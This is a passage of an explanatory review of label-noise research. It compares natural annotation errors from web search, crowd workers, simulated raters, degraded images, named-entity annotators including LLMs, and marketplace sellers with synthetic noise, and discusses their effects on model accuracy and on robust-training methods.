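Earlier experiments with random labels suggested that networks learn general patterns first and memorise the wrong labels later. When this happens, accuracy on clean test images rises to a peak and then falls, so stopping training early limits the harm. Jiang and colleagues saw this with random flips, but web errors produced a much smaller fall, and almost none on Cars. At 40 per cent noise, the accuracy of a network fine-tuned on Cars fell from 69.3 per cent to 56.8 with flips, but only from 82.2 to 81.4 with web errors. The researchers suggest that networks may not learn general patterns first when the errors come from the web, and they warn that early stopping may not help much.

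However, the fall would also be small if the network memorised the web errors late in training but lost little accuracy by doing so. A small fall does not mean that the errors were harmless, either. When the Cars networks trained from scratch on 50 per cent flips, accuracy peaked at 14.6 per cent and ended at 14.0, because they never learned much.

The team then tried several robust-training methods, which are meant to limit the damage from wrong labels. Their own method, MentorMix, builds on two older ideas. It gives less weight to high-loss examples, which are more likely to be mislabelled, and it trains on blends of two images, preferring low-loss images as partners. For networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet, MentorMix raised the average score from 58.3 to 70.9 per cent with flips, but only from 64.9 to 67.0 per cent with web errors. Flips therefore gave lower scores than web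 errors without MentorMix but higher scores with it, so which kind of error is worse depends on how the network is trained.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that web errors are less harmful but harder to overcome. A robust method may improve accuracy even on clean data, so the harm is best measured against the same method's clean score. To check the conclusion more closely, the next table uses their published scores for networks trained from scratch and subtracts each method's average over all ten noise rates from its clean score.

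| Dataset and errors | Harm with standard training | Harm with MentorMix |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, flips | 14.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Mini-ImageNet, web errors | 6.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Cars, flips | 36.7 points | 24.4 points |
| Cars, web errors | 13.1 points | 8.2 points |

The conclusion holds on Mini-ImageNet and, if anything, is understated. MentorMix removed most of the harm from flips but none from web errors. It gained 2.1 points with web errors, less than the 3.4 points it gained with no noise. On Cars, it removed about a third of the harm from each type of error, so web errors were proportionally no harder to overcome. Ordinary dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did slightly better than MentorMix on Cars with web errors, averaging 84.1 per cent against 83.6.

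A likely reason for the Mini-ImageNet result is that methods of this kind pick out examples whose labels the network gives a low probability. The network gives "ladybird" a higher probability for a photograph of a fly than it gives "piano" for a photograph of a dog, so the method may keep the mislabelled fly.

### Different pictures as well as different labels

Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks tolerate web errors because the wrong pictures resemble the right ones. They also say that web errors, unlike flips, depend on the individual picture and often show things that belong to none of the dataset's classes. For example, a Civic is easy to mistake for an Accord from the side but not from the front, and the wrong results for "ladybird" include flies and other insects that Mini-ImageNet has no class for.

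The last difference makes the comparison hard to interpret. If 40 per cent of the labels in each arm are wrong, then 40 per cent of the dog photographs in the flipped arm have some other label, and the test set is full of similar photographs. In the web arm, every dog photograph that remains from the original dataset is still labelled as a dog. The errors are in the added pictures. If one of these shows a fly labelled as a ladybird, the network can memorise that label with little effect on its test accuracy, because the test set contains no flies. The two arms have the same nominal noise rate, but the web arm probably has far fewer wrong labels among the kinds of picture in the test set.

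The dataset does not record how many of the web errors belong to another of its classes, because the annotators said only whether a label was correct, not what the picture showed. An oracle arm is impossible for images that belong to none of the classes, since there is no correct label to give them.

The team checked two other possible explanations by building the web arm differently. In one version, every picture came from the web, including the correctly labelled ones, to test whether the network was simply telling web pictures from the originals. The other version left out the results of searches that had started from a picture instead of a class name. For Mini-ImageNet networks trained from scratch, final accuracy varied across the ten noise rates with a standard deviation of 19.5 points for flips, 8.8 for the original web arm, and 6.8 and 7.7 for the two alternatives. The result does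 not depend on mixing two sources of pictures. But all three web versions contain pictures from outside the dataset's classes, so the main difficulty remains.

### Crowd labels on the same pictures

The remedy is to change only the labels. Wei and colleagues did this with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the 50,000 of CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to relabel the images, and called the results CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. If the original labels are treated as correct, researchers can use these datasets to test how natural label errors affect a model.

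Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and Wei and colleagues made five sets of labels from their votes. Three of the sets use one vote per image and have noise rates of 17.2, 18.1 and 17.6 per cent. The fourth uses the majority vote, with ties broken at random, and has a rate of 9.0 per cent. The fifth, called "worst", has a rate of 40.2 per cent. CIFAR-100N has one vote per image, and 40.2 per cent of those votes are wrong. Grouping the 100 classes into 20 broader ones lowers this to 25.6 per cent.

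To build the "worst" set, the researchers used a wrong vote whenever at least one of an image's three votes was wrong. Each error is a real worker's mistake, but this selection makes errors far more frequent than in any one worker's labels. An image that workers get wrong 10 per cent of the time has a 27 per cent chance of a wrong label in this set. The single-vote and majority sets are therefore better guides to the harm label errors would do in a real project.

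Some of the errors come from the workers rather than from difficult pictures. Wei and colleagues divided the images at random into ten batches, which should have been equally hard. Yet in one of the single-vote sets, the noise rate was 28.2 per cent in the third batch and 12.9 per cent in the fifth. The workers must account for most of that difference, and the researchers suspect that more of them submitted careless answers in the third batch.

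Some of the recorded errors in CIFAR-100N are also debatable. A photograph of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man", which is also a class. These workers read the picture correctly, but their label counts as an error because it differs from the official one, and a network that learns it will score lower on a test labeled by the same convention.

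Wei and colleagues compared crowd labels, cluster by cluster, with synthetic labels drawn from the crowd's transition matrix (see the first section). To test whether the difference was more than chance, they measured the squared distance between the two sets of label frequencies in each cluster. They then did the same for two versions of the synthetic labels, which differ only by chance and by small changes in the clustering. If human errors depended only on the class, the two kinds of distance would be about equal.

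A t-test on CIFAR-10N rejected the hypothesis that human errors depend only on an image's class, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the ten repeats behind it reuse the same images and votes. But when each class was tested separately, the test still rejected the hypothesis at the 0.05 level for every class except "automobile". On CIFAR-100N, it did so for only about half of the classes. Wei and colleagues infer that human errors may depend only on the class in the other half. However, the test is weaker on CIFAR-100N, where each cluster has about 100 images instead of 1,000, so it could easily miss errors that depend on more than the class.

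The synthetic labels differ from the crowd's only in which images within a class are mislabelled, so the two sets are also well matched for comparing training results. Wei and colleagues trained the same network on both, with five runs each. On the original labels, it scored 92.9 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 76.7 per cent for CIFAR-100. The table shows how far accuracy fell below those scores.

| Label set | Noise rate | Loss with crowd labels | Loss with class-dependent labels |
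|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | 5.2 points | 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-10N, single vote (mean of three sets) | 17.7% | 7.4 points | 1.9 points |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | 40.2% | 15.2 points | 6.2 points |
| CIFAR-100N, single vote | 40.2% | 21.2 points | 20.0 points |

On CIFAR-10, synthetic errors badly underestimate the harm from real ones. A team that estimated the transition matrix perfectly and injected errors from it would expect single-vote labels to lower accuracy by 1.9 points, about a quarter of the true drop. The gap in points is widest for the "worst" set, but the estimate is proportionally furthest off for majority-vote labels, the kind that careful projects use.

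On CIFAR-100, training with synthetic errors gives a result within 1.2 points of training with real ones. This may be because a matrix for 100 classes describes errors in much finer detail. CIFAR-10 has one row for all cat photographs, whereas CIFAR-100 has separate rows for many similar animals. If so, a team could improve its synthetic errors by splitting broad classes and estimating a row for each smaller group, though Wei and colleagues did not try this.

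These results are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues because the two studies compared natural errors with different kinds of synthetic noise. Jiang and colleagues found that web errors did less harm than symmetric flips, while Wei and colleagues found that crowd errors did more harm than class-dependent flips that copied the crowd's own confusions. Wei and colleagues did not train any models with symmetric flips at the crowd's noise rates, so their study doesn't show whether crowd errors do more or less harm than symmetric flips.

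Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorised images more readily when the labels came from people than when they came from the matching synthetic rule. They counted an image as memorised once the network gave any class a probability above 95 per cent, which is a looser definition than reproducing the wrong label, and they tracked right and wrong predictions separately. They attribute this difference to people making mistakes on misleading pictures. If a blurred cat looks like a dog, the label "dog" fits what the network has learned from other images, whereas a sharp picture of a cat with the same label is an exception that the network has to learn individually.

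Some robust methods worked very well on the human errors in CIFAR-10N. DivideMix treats examples with a high loss as unlabelled and uses two networks to relabel them. It scored 92.6 per cent on the "worst" crowd labels, compared with 77.7 for standard training, and 93.6 on the synthetic version. It therefore removed most of the harm and most of the gap between the two kinds of error. DivideMix also uses stronger data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), which raised its score on clean labels to 95.4, but this can explain only a small part of the gain. So robust methods can handle some natural errors, although they struggled with web errors on Mini-ImageNet.

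### Simulated raters

Crowd labels are expensive, and researchers cannot choose their noise rate. In *A Realistic Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) used models instead of crowd workers. They trained a pool of networks with different designs on about half of a dataset, using correct labels, and had these "raters" label the other half. Each image then received the label of one rater chosen at random. The researchers controlled the noise rate by changing how long the raters trained, because shorter training made them less accurate. On CIFAR-10, raters mislabelled 11 per cent of images after 80,000 training steps and 48 per cent after 5,000.

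To judge whether the simulated raters' errors were realistic, they used CIFAR-10H, a collection of about 50 human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. They calculated the share of wrong labels for each image and plotted the distribution. Most images had few or no human errors, while a small number had many. The simulated raters produced the same lopsided distribution, but random flips did not. If 10.8 per cent of labels are flipped at random and each image has 50 labels, nearly every image will have a few errors, and only about one in 300 will have none.

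This is a fairly easy test to pass. Passing it shows that the errors cluster on some images, but not that people find those images difficult or that the simulated raters give the same wrong answers as people. Gu and colleagues say they were not trying to match individual images. A later version of the study compared the labels image by image and found that the simulated labels were closer to human labels than symmetric or class-dependent flips were.

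They then compared simulated errors with symmetric flips at equal noise rates on four tasks. Two of the tasks had many classes. The other two, spotting tumour tissue in microscope images (PatchCamelyon) and telling cats from dogs, had only two classes each. The table gives the accuracy of standard training.

| Task | Noise rate | Simulated raters | Symmetric flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 25% | 58.8 | 42.3 |
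| | 43% | 46.7 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 11% | 83.6 | 78.7 |
| | 48% | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| PatchCamelyon (2 classes) | 10% | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| | 23% | 75.7 | 81.6 |
| Cats and dogs (2 classes) | 9% | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| | 29% | 82.0 | 82.7 |

With 100 classes, the raters' errors, like web errors, did much less harm than random flips, but with two classes they did at least as much. Gu and colleagues attribute this difference to where the mistakes fall. A rater that confuses two breeds of mammal blurs the boundary between those breeds but leaves the one between mammals and vehicles intact, while random flips disturb every boundary. With two classes there is only one boundary, so all the raters' mistakes fall on it.

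Symmetric flips should become milder as the number of classes grows, but only when there is plenty of data. The CIFAR-100 result doesn't contradict this, because each class had only about 250 training images, too few for the flips to cancel out reliably. The raters' errors were also less harmful because the labels they chose were nearly right.

Robust methods again helped more against random flips than against simulated rater errors. One such method is Co-Teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other. On CIFAR-10 at 19 per cent noise, it raised accuracy from 72.9 to 86.2 per cent with flips, but only from 78.4 to 81.6 per cent with simulated raters. Accuracy was therefore lower with flips before Co-Teaching was applied and higher with flips afterwards, the same reversal seen with MentorMix on Mini-ImageNet. A developer who tested Co-Teaching only on flips would have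 expected about four times the gain it gave on the more realistic errors.

### Degraded pictures

In Gu and colleagues' simulation, the errors come from the raters' lack of skill. Islam and colleagues wanted to control the difficulty of the picture instead. For CIFAR-10, their benchmark of degraded inputs, CILN (introduced in the first section), combines 15 kinds of damage with three levels of severity. One of four classifiers, chosen at random, labels each damaged image. The 45 combinations have noise rates from 8 to 75 per cent. The researchers can then train a network on the damaged pictures or put the labels back on the clean ones.

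They tested realism in two ways. First, they checked whether errors depended on the individual image by measuring how far each image's label probabilities lay from the average for its class. This distance, which is always zero for class-dependent noise, was above zero in all 45 combinations. Second, they too used CIFAR-10H to compare the labels with human ones. They measured the total variation distance between the two sets of label probabilities, which is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. At similar noise rates, CILN's labels appeared closer to human ones than those of Gu and colleagues did. The distances were 0.133 for CILN and 0.180 for Gu and colleagues at about 10 per cent noise, and 0.486 and 0.742 at about 47 per cent.

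Some of the distances in this comparison appear too large. The average distance between two sets of labels for the same images cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Human labels in CIFAR-10H are wrong about 5 per cent of the time, according to Wei and colleagues, and the noisiest labels from the simulated raters are wrong 47.8 per cent of the time, so the distance between them can be at most about 0.53. The reported distance of 0.742 is impossible if it and the error rates describe the same labels on the same images. The distances for the two less noisy sets are also too large, but CILN's are within the limit. CILN's labels may still be more humanlike than the simulated raters', but these figures do not establish it.

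Islam and colleagues also found that mild damage, especially from weather effects and changes in brightness, gives the most humanlike labels. This follows partly from the distance measure, which can never be smaller than the difference between the two error rates. Labels that are 47 per cent wrong must therefore be at least 0.42 away from human labels that are 5 per cent wrong. The researchers caution that CIFAR-10H does not show how people would label badly damaged pictures.

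As mentioned in the first section, Co-Teaching and DivideMix failed on CILN. This happened at high noise rates. Networks scored about the same with CILN's errors as with the simulated raters' errors when the noise rate was 10 to 20 per cent, but the scores differed at nearly 50 per cent, as these accuracies for networks trained on clean pictures show.

| Source of the errors | Noise rate | Standard training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
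|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated raters | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Lost contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Grainy pictures (Gaussian noise) | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

With the label errors from damaged pictures, both robust methods did much worse than training with no precaution. Islam and colleagues trace the failure to what they call attractor classes. When pictures became grainy, the classifiers called many of them frogs. The share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24 per cent of the images with that label showed frogs. If frogs were originally a tenth of the data, wrong "frog" labels account for about half of all the errors. A network soon learns such a common label, so the mislabelled images have a low loss and the robust methods keep them as clean.

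Co-Teaching did equally badly when the network was given the clean pictures (44.9 per cent) and the grainy ones (44.7). The researchers also suggest that a wrong label may suit the damaged picture, because a grainy bird really does look like a frog, but this result shows that cannot be the main reason here. Images that were ambiguous from the start did not cause the failures either. When the researchers kept only images that all four classifiers had labelled correctly before the damage, Co-Teaching still scored just 46.4 per cent on the clean pictures. The attractor may depend on the classifiers as well as the damage, and a different four might have sent the grainy pictures to another class.

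## Named entities: six kinds of natural error on the same sentences

*NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared models trained on the same sentences with natural errors from six sources, errors copied from their transition matrix, and symmetric flips. None of the image studies had compared all three kinds of error on the same inputs. Natural errors did far more harm than random flips in this task, although web errors had done less harm than random flips to image classifiers.

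### Finding the names in a sentence

Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and sorting them by type. The usual types are person, organisation, location and miscellaneous, which includes nationalities and events. One news report in the standard dataset, CoNLL-03, begins "England manager Glenn Hoddle called up uncapped Everton defender Andy Hinchcliffe on Sunday". Hoddle and Hinchcliffe are persons. Everton is an organisation, and so is England, which here means the football team. Rücker and Akbik (2023) found England labelled as a location and corrected the label in *CleanCoNLL*.

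The model labels every word, using O for words outside any name. An annotator can make four kinds of error: missing Everton (a missing name), marking Sunday as a name (a false positive), labeling England as a location (a wrong type) or marking Hoddle without Glenn (a partial match).

A model that found no names at all would still label most words correctly, so researchers score whole names. Precision, P, is the share of marked names that are right in both extent and type. Recall, R, is the share of true names that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

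F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 can also measure the quality of a set of labels. The text contains 9,685 names. One of the six label sets marks 7,329 names, and 5,846 of those are correct, so its precision is 79.8 per cent, its recall is 60.4 per cent and its F1 is 68.7. Merdjanovska and colleagues define the noise level of a label set as 100 minus its F1, which is 31.3 per cent here. The share of words with a wrong label is much lower, because most words are not part of a name and nearly all of those are correctly labelled O.

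### Six label sets and an oracle

The training data is 5,885 sentences from 400 news articles. The oracle arm uses the corrected labels of Rücker and Akbik, who changed 7.0 per cent of the labels in CoNLL-03. They linked names to Wikipedia pages to settle what each one referred to. They also trained models on most of the corpus, used those models to label the rest, and reviewed every disagreement by hand.

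The other six label sets cover the same sentences.

| Source | How it produced the labels | Noise level | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | The original CoNLL-03 annotation | 5.5% | Wrong type (74%) |
| Crowd, best case | The correct label if any worker gave it, otherwise the majority's | 15.3% | Missing name (60%) |
| Crowd, majority | A plain majority vote | 36.6% | Missing name (62%) |
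| Knowledge base | Matching words against lists of names from Wikidata and other sites | 31.3% | Missing name (65%) |
| Heuristics | A vote among 16 rules, name lists and models trained on other texts | 40.4% | Wrong type (36%) |
| GPT-3.5 | A prompt with one worked example | 45.6% | False positive (45%) |

The oracle contains a few errors. Rücker and Akbik checked 100 sentences on which different versions of the labels disagreed, and found about 1 per cent of names wrong in their own version and about 10 per cent in the original. Some of their decisions are also conventions, such as labelling every named airport as an organisation, even in "the flight to Atlanta", where a reader might well take "Atlanta" to mean the city.

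This problem is more serious in a smaller German version of the experiment. Many of the differences between the old and revised German labels involve adjectives derived from names, which the old labels include and the revised ones mostly leave out. A model trained on the old labels scored 79.0 on the revised test set, compared with 90.2 for one trained on the revised labels. Much of that 11-point difference may come from learning a different rule for these adjectives.

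### Drawing errors from a measured matrix

The synthetic arm needs errors that resemble each natural set as closely as a transition matrix allows. Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow (2021), in *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, give the usual way to estimate one from examples that have both a correct and a noisy label:

M_ij = m_ij / n_i,

where n_i is the number of examples whose correct label is i, and m_ij is how many of those the noisy source labelled j. Suppose 1,000 words belong to organisations, and a noisy source labels 400 of them O and 50 of them as locations. The row for organisations then has 0.40 for O, 0.05 for location and, if there are no other errors, 0.55 for organisation.

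Merdjanovska and colleagues filled in such a matrix for each of the six natural sets by comparing the set's labels with the oracle's, word by word. They then took the correct labels and replaced them at random, using the probabilities in the matrix. The resulting set has word-level errors at about the same rates as the natural set, but they fall on random members of each class. Finally, they trained the same model on both sets.

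In practice, a project would have to estimate the matrix from a small checked sample. Hedderich and colleagues show that, with n_i checked examples of class i, the estimate of each entry M_ij has a variance of M_ij(1 − M_ij)/n_i. An entry of 0.30 estimated from 100 examples has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The NoiseBench team avoided this uncertainty because they had the correct label for every word. If class-dependent noise fails to reproduce the natural result here, a poorly estimated matrix cannot be the reason.

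Hedderich and colleagues also point out that many earlier experiments are circular. Researchers who propose a correction for class-dependent noise often test it on errors they generated by a class-dependent rule, so the correction works, as expected. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024) describes a test on natural errors in a set of images of small crustaceans. Methods that rely on a transition matrix did poorly even when they were given the true matrix.

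### Natural errors against two synthetic versions

The team fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large, a language model pretrained on text in many languages, three times on each label set. Each run used 4,879 of the sentences for training and the rest for tuning. With correct labels, the model scored 94.0 on a corrected test set. The table gives the F1 for each noisy label set, with its noise level in brackets.

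| Source | Natural errors | Errors drawn from the matrix | Symmetric flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89.8 (5.5%) | 93.7 (5.9%) | 93.8 (5.4%) |
| Crowd, best case | 86.7 (15.3%) | 88.9 (17.9%) | 92.8 (16.1%) |
| Crowd, majority | 70.5 (36.6%) | 72.4 (41.3%) | 88.4 (36.7%) |
| Knowledge base | 70.8 (31.3%) | 74.5 (39.2%) | 90.0 (31.7%) |
| Heuristics | 65.9 (40.4%) | 63.1 (41.2%) | 91.7 (42.2%) |
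| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 (45.6%) | 68.6 (47.2%) | 89.7 (47.3%) |

The model scored an average of 2.5 points lower with natural errors than with errors drawn from the matrix, and about 17 points lower than with symmetric flips. The matrix therefore accounts for roughly 85 per cent of the difference between flips and natural errors. A team that knows its matrix can predict most of the harm, at least when the labels are very noisy. Testing with symmetric flips will miss nearly all of it.

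The counting argument for random flips may explain this. Symmetric flips at these rates leave the correct label the most common within every class, but annotators and rules tend to leave particular kinds of name unmarked, so O can become the most common label for a whole class. This probably happened to miscellaneous names in the knowledge base's labels. The model trained on those labels found only 13.8 per cent of the miscellaneous names in the test set, although 98.6 per cent of the ones it marked were right. Hedderich and colleagues measured this directly in Estonian text that they had labelled from Wikidata lists. In several of their seven label sets, a wrong label was more common than the right one for at least one class.

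The average doesn't show how badly synthetic errors understated the harm on the cleanest labels. Expert errors lowered the model's score by 4.2 points, while errors drawn from the expert matrix lowered it by 0.3, almost the same as symmetric flips. A team with carefully made labels would have concluded from either synthetic arm that cleaning them was pointless. Synthetic errors also failed to reproduce most of the harm from majority-vote labels in CIFAR-10N.

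Natural errors did 6.0 points more harm than synthetic ones for GPT-3.5, the only language-model teacher of the six, but 2.8 points less harm for the heuristics. Variation between training runs is too small to explain this reversal. However, the team drew only one synthetic set per source, so the three runs do not measure how much another draw would change the score.

The reversal may occur because concentrated errors can leave part of a class learnable. If a source gives 60 per cent of organisations the same wrong label and the errors are spread evenly, a model will tend to get every organisation wrong. If the errors always fall on the same organisations, the model can still learn the other 40 per cent. The model trained on the heuristic labels found only 34.6 per cent of the organisations, so the error rate for that class was probably in this range. This is at best part of the explanation,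 because the same argument should apply to miscellaneous names in the knowledge-base set, where natural errors did more harm overall.

### A match by word and a mismatch by name

In all six cases, the synthetic set has the same word-level noise as the natural set it is matched to, but more name-level noise. The difference is largest for the knowledge base, where name-level noise is 39.2 per cent in the synthetic set and 31.3 per cent in the natural set.

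Names with several words are the likely cause. A knowledge base that doesn't contain Glenn Hoddle will usually miss both words together. If it misses 30 per cent of two-word names, 70 per cent remain intact. A rule that changes each word separately with a probability of 30 per cent produces the same number of wrong words, but leaves only 49 per cent of the names intact (0.7 × 0.7).

Damaging more names should lower the synthetic version's score, so the mismatch makes natural errors look less harmful than they are. The two crowd sets allow a rough estimate of the effect. Between their synthetic versions, the noise level rises by 23.4 points and F1 falls by 16.5, or about 0.7 points of F1 per point of noise. At that rate, the knowledge-base gap would be about 9 points at equal noise instead of 3.7. This estimate is crude because the two crowd sets also differ in their kinds of error. The heuristics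 result would still be reversed after this adjustment, because its two noise levels differ by only 0.8 points.

However, a model that has seen many intact names may find it easy to ignore an odd error like a label on half a name. In the examples from Merdjanovska and colleagues, the crowd marked "Sunday" as a name and left out "Olympic", while the synthetic rule marked "cycling" and left out "Zurich". Synthetic errors may do less harm partly because they break up names and partly because they fall on easy words. A control that changed whole names would separate these two effects and also match the noise at both levels.

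### How early the model learns each kind of error

To see when the model starts to learn the errors, the team extended training from 10 passes through the data to 100. After each pass, they scored the model's predictions on the training sentences against both the noisy labels it was learning from and the correct ones. A higher score against the noisy labels means the model has begun to reproduce the errors.

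With errors drawn from the matrix, the model scored higher against the correct labels than the noisy ones during the early passes, and only later memorised the errors. With natural errors, it scored higher against the noisy labels from the start. In both cases, it ended up agreeing almost perfectly with the noisy labels. The team saw the same difference in a smaller model. For German, they had only natural errors, and the model again memorised them from the start. A model that started from random weights also memorised natural errors early, so pre-training is not the only reason this happens.

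A second analysis split the names in the test set into those the model had seen in training with a correct label, those it had seen with a wrong label, and new names. With natural errors, the model did badly on the names it had seen mislabelled. With synthetic errors at the two lowest noise levels, it ignored the errors and did about as well on mislabelled names as on correctly labelled ones.

Part of the low score surely comes from names with natural label errors being harder. Models often missed organisations and miscellaneous names even after training on correct labels, but they labelled organisations as locations only when the training labels contained the same error. After training on the expert labels, the model's recall for organisations was 81.9 per cent, down from 94.6, and its precision for locations was 81.1 per cent, down from 93.9. Its recall for persons hardly changed. The model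 was repeating the England error in new sentences. Such cases were common in CoNLL-03, and they are one reason the corrected version of the whole corpus has 1,169 more organisations and 1,246 fewer locations.

Early stopping helps little if the model memorises the errors at once. When the team used the correct test labels to pick the best of the ten training passes, which no real project could do, the average score over the six noisy sets rose by only 0.7 points. The best of six robust-training methods added 1.7 points. Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Token-Level Metrics for Detecting Incorrect Gold Annotations in Named Entity Recognition*, found that wrong labels are easier to detect before the model memorises them, which leaves little time to detect natural errors.

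Removing every sentence with an error helped much more, adding 10.3 points on average. Training on only the 1,705 sentences that GPT-3.5 labelled perfectly gave an F1 of 75.7, compared with 62.6 for all 4,879. With the expert labels, dropping the 396 sentences with errors gave 90.3, still 3.7 points below training on corrected labels. Dropping a sentence discards its correct labels along with the wrong ones. Merdjanovska and Akbik also found that relabelling suspect words works better than excluding them.

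### Newer language models as annotators

GPT-3.5 is now a weak annotator. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b label the same sentences with three prompts. The table shows how accurate the labels were, how the errors divided among the four types, and how well XLM-RoBERTa-large did after training on the labels.

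| Annotator and prompt | F1 of labels | Missing | False positive | Wrong type | Partial | F1 of student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, detailed prompt | 85.0 | 27% | 16% | 29% | 28% | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, automatically refined prompt | 80.5 | 21% | 19% | 50% | 10% | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, basic prompt | 75.1 | 17% | 43% | 32% | 8% | 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.4 | 24% | 47% | 26% | 4% | 57.6 |

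With correct labels the student scored 94.8, so even the best of these label sets lowered its score by 10.4 points. In each row the student scored within about five points of the F1 of the labels it was trained on. With symmetric flips, by contrast, labels with an F1 of 52.7 produced a model that scored 89.7.

The mix of errors also varied with the prompt and the task. False positives made up 16 per cent of one model's errors under one prompt and 43 per cent under another, so a transition matrix measured for a language model may stop being valid when the prompt changes. In a dataset with only two entity types, chemicals and diseases, most errors were missing names or false positives, and fewer than 1 per cent were wrong types.

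The 2026 study compared the student's mistakes on four test sets with the teacher's labels for the same text to find out which errors pass from teacher to student. About 80 per cent of the student's missing names and partial matches occurred where the teacher had also made an error. The figure was 63 per cent for false positives and 55 per cent for wrong types. These shares overstate what the student inherited, because some passages are hard for any model. The study had no control student trained on correct labels. Such a student's mistakes would also overlap with the teacher's, and only the overlap above that level would be inherited.

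A further test supports the view that wrong labels cause most of the drop in scores. When the researchers left only the mislabeled words out of the training signal and kept the rest of each sentence, the scores came close to those with correct labels. They needed the oracle to identify the mislabeled words. Their practical methods, which rely on the model's confidence instead, recovered 0.8 to 2.0 points on average, depending on the dataset.

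The study has no synthetic arm, so it does not show whether the 6.0-point gap for GPT-3.5 also holds for better annotators. A smaller noise level is no guarantee that it would shrink, given how badly the synthetic arm failed for the experts. (AlleNoise, a dataset of sellers' mistakes in product categories, offers a comparison with several injection rules.)

### Changing the labels and nothing else

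Few training sets have a corrected version, but a frontier model can now produce one cheaply. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, did this for the related task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. They used two models to relabel the standard training corpus, SemCor, which has 226,036 words labelled with senses from the dictionary WordNet. GPT-5.5 cost $866, and its labels differed from the originals on 21.3 per cent of the words. The open model Gemma 4 31B cost $155, and its labels differed on 21.9 per cent.

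The researchers then retrained three older systems on each version with the same architecture and settings. The table shows accuracy after training on the original labels and after training on GPT-5.5's, measured on two test sets that had not been relabelled.

| System | Standard test, original labels | Standard test, relabelled | Corrected test, original labels | Corrected test, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
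| BEM | 77.7 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 84.8 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 |

The new labels added 2.4 to 3.4 points on the standard test and 5.3 to 6.2 on the corrected one. Philippov and colleagues attribute the larger gains to cleaner test labels. Part of the difference must come from the corrected test leaving out words with only one sense, on which no system can improve. Gemma's labels added 2.0 to 2.5 points on the standard test. The baselines are single runs, but all three systems improved with both sets of new labels.

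WordNet lists a word's most frequent sense first, and the gains suggest that the original labels chose that sense too often. With GPT-5.5's labels, accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on test words whose correct sense is not the first one, and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the others. Symmetric flips would not have reproduced this pattern, since they do not favour the first sense.

Frontier models make mistakes too, so the 21 per cent measures how often the model disagreed with the old labels, not how often those labels were wrong. Nobody checked the changed labels against expert judgement, and the researchers warn against reading every change as a correction. Agreement between two models doesn't prove that a label is right either. On 307 difficult test words, with similar senses grouped together, three frontier models agreed with one another much more than three human reviewers did (0.93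 against 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case all three reviewers read "negotiation" as an activity, while all three models read it as a discussion, which was also the old label.

The better evidence is that systems trained on the new labels matched the standard test's human labels more closely, which would be unlikely if the model had mainly added its own mistakes. Errors that remain after relabelling usually make the measured harm too small, because the improved arm falls short of a true oracle arm. The measured harm can be too large when the same model influences the test labels. On a third test set, where GPT-5.5 had helped choose which labels human reviewers would reconsider, its training labels appeared to add 6.8 to 7.9 points, and Philippov and colleagues treat that result only as confirmation.

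## Product categories: sellers' mistakes against four injection rules

In named entity recognition, errors drawn from a measured transition matrix did most of the harm that natural errors did. Injected errors reproduced much less of the harm from sellers' mistakes on Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. In *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) injected errors under four different rules and found that these errors lowered a classifier's accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Sellers' mistakes lowered it by 11 points at the same noise rate.

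### Half a million titles with two labels each

The classifier assigns each product to a category using only the product's title. Allegro has more than 23,000 categories, arranged in a tree, and sellers choose one when they list a product. One seller listed a mobile phone, the "Emporia PURE V25 BLACK", under phone batteries. *Trust no one, not even your training data!* (2023), an earlier article by Allegro's researchers, explains that such errors occur because many categories are similar, some products have no suitable category, and the tree changes over time.

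The AlleNoise dataset has 502,310 product titles from January 2022 in 5,692 categories, machine-translated from Polish into English. Each title has both the category the seller chose and the correct one, so the team could train oracle, natural and synthetic arms on the same titles. The two categories differ for 74,094 products, or 15 per cent.

### Four rules at the same noise rate

Each injection rule changed 15 per cent of the correct labels. Symmetric noise can relabel an electric toothbrush as a winter tyre. The next-class rule moves a label to the next category in the list, whatever it is. The within-branch rule moves a label to another category under the same parent, so summer tyres are labelled as winter tyres, winter tyres as all-season, and all-season tyres as summer. For the last rule, the researchers counted how often their classifier confused one category with another on a held-out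 8 per cent of the data, and drew wrong labels from those counts.

They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on each version and tested it on correctly labelled products, using five splits of the data. They also ran the experiments with synthetic noise at a 40 per cent noise level.

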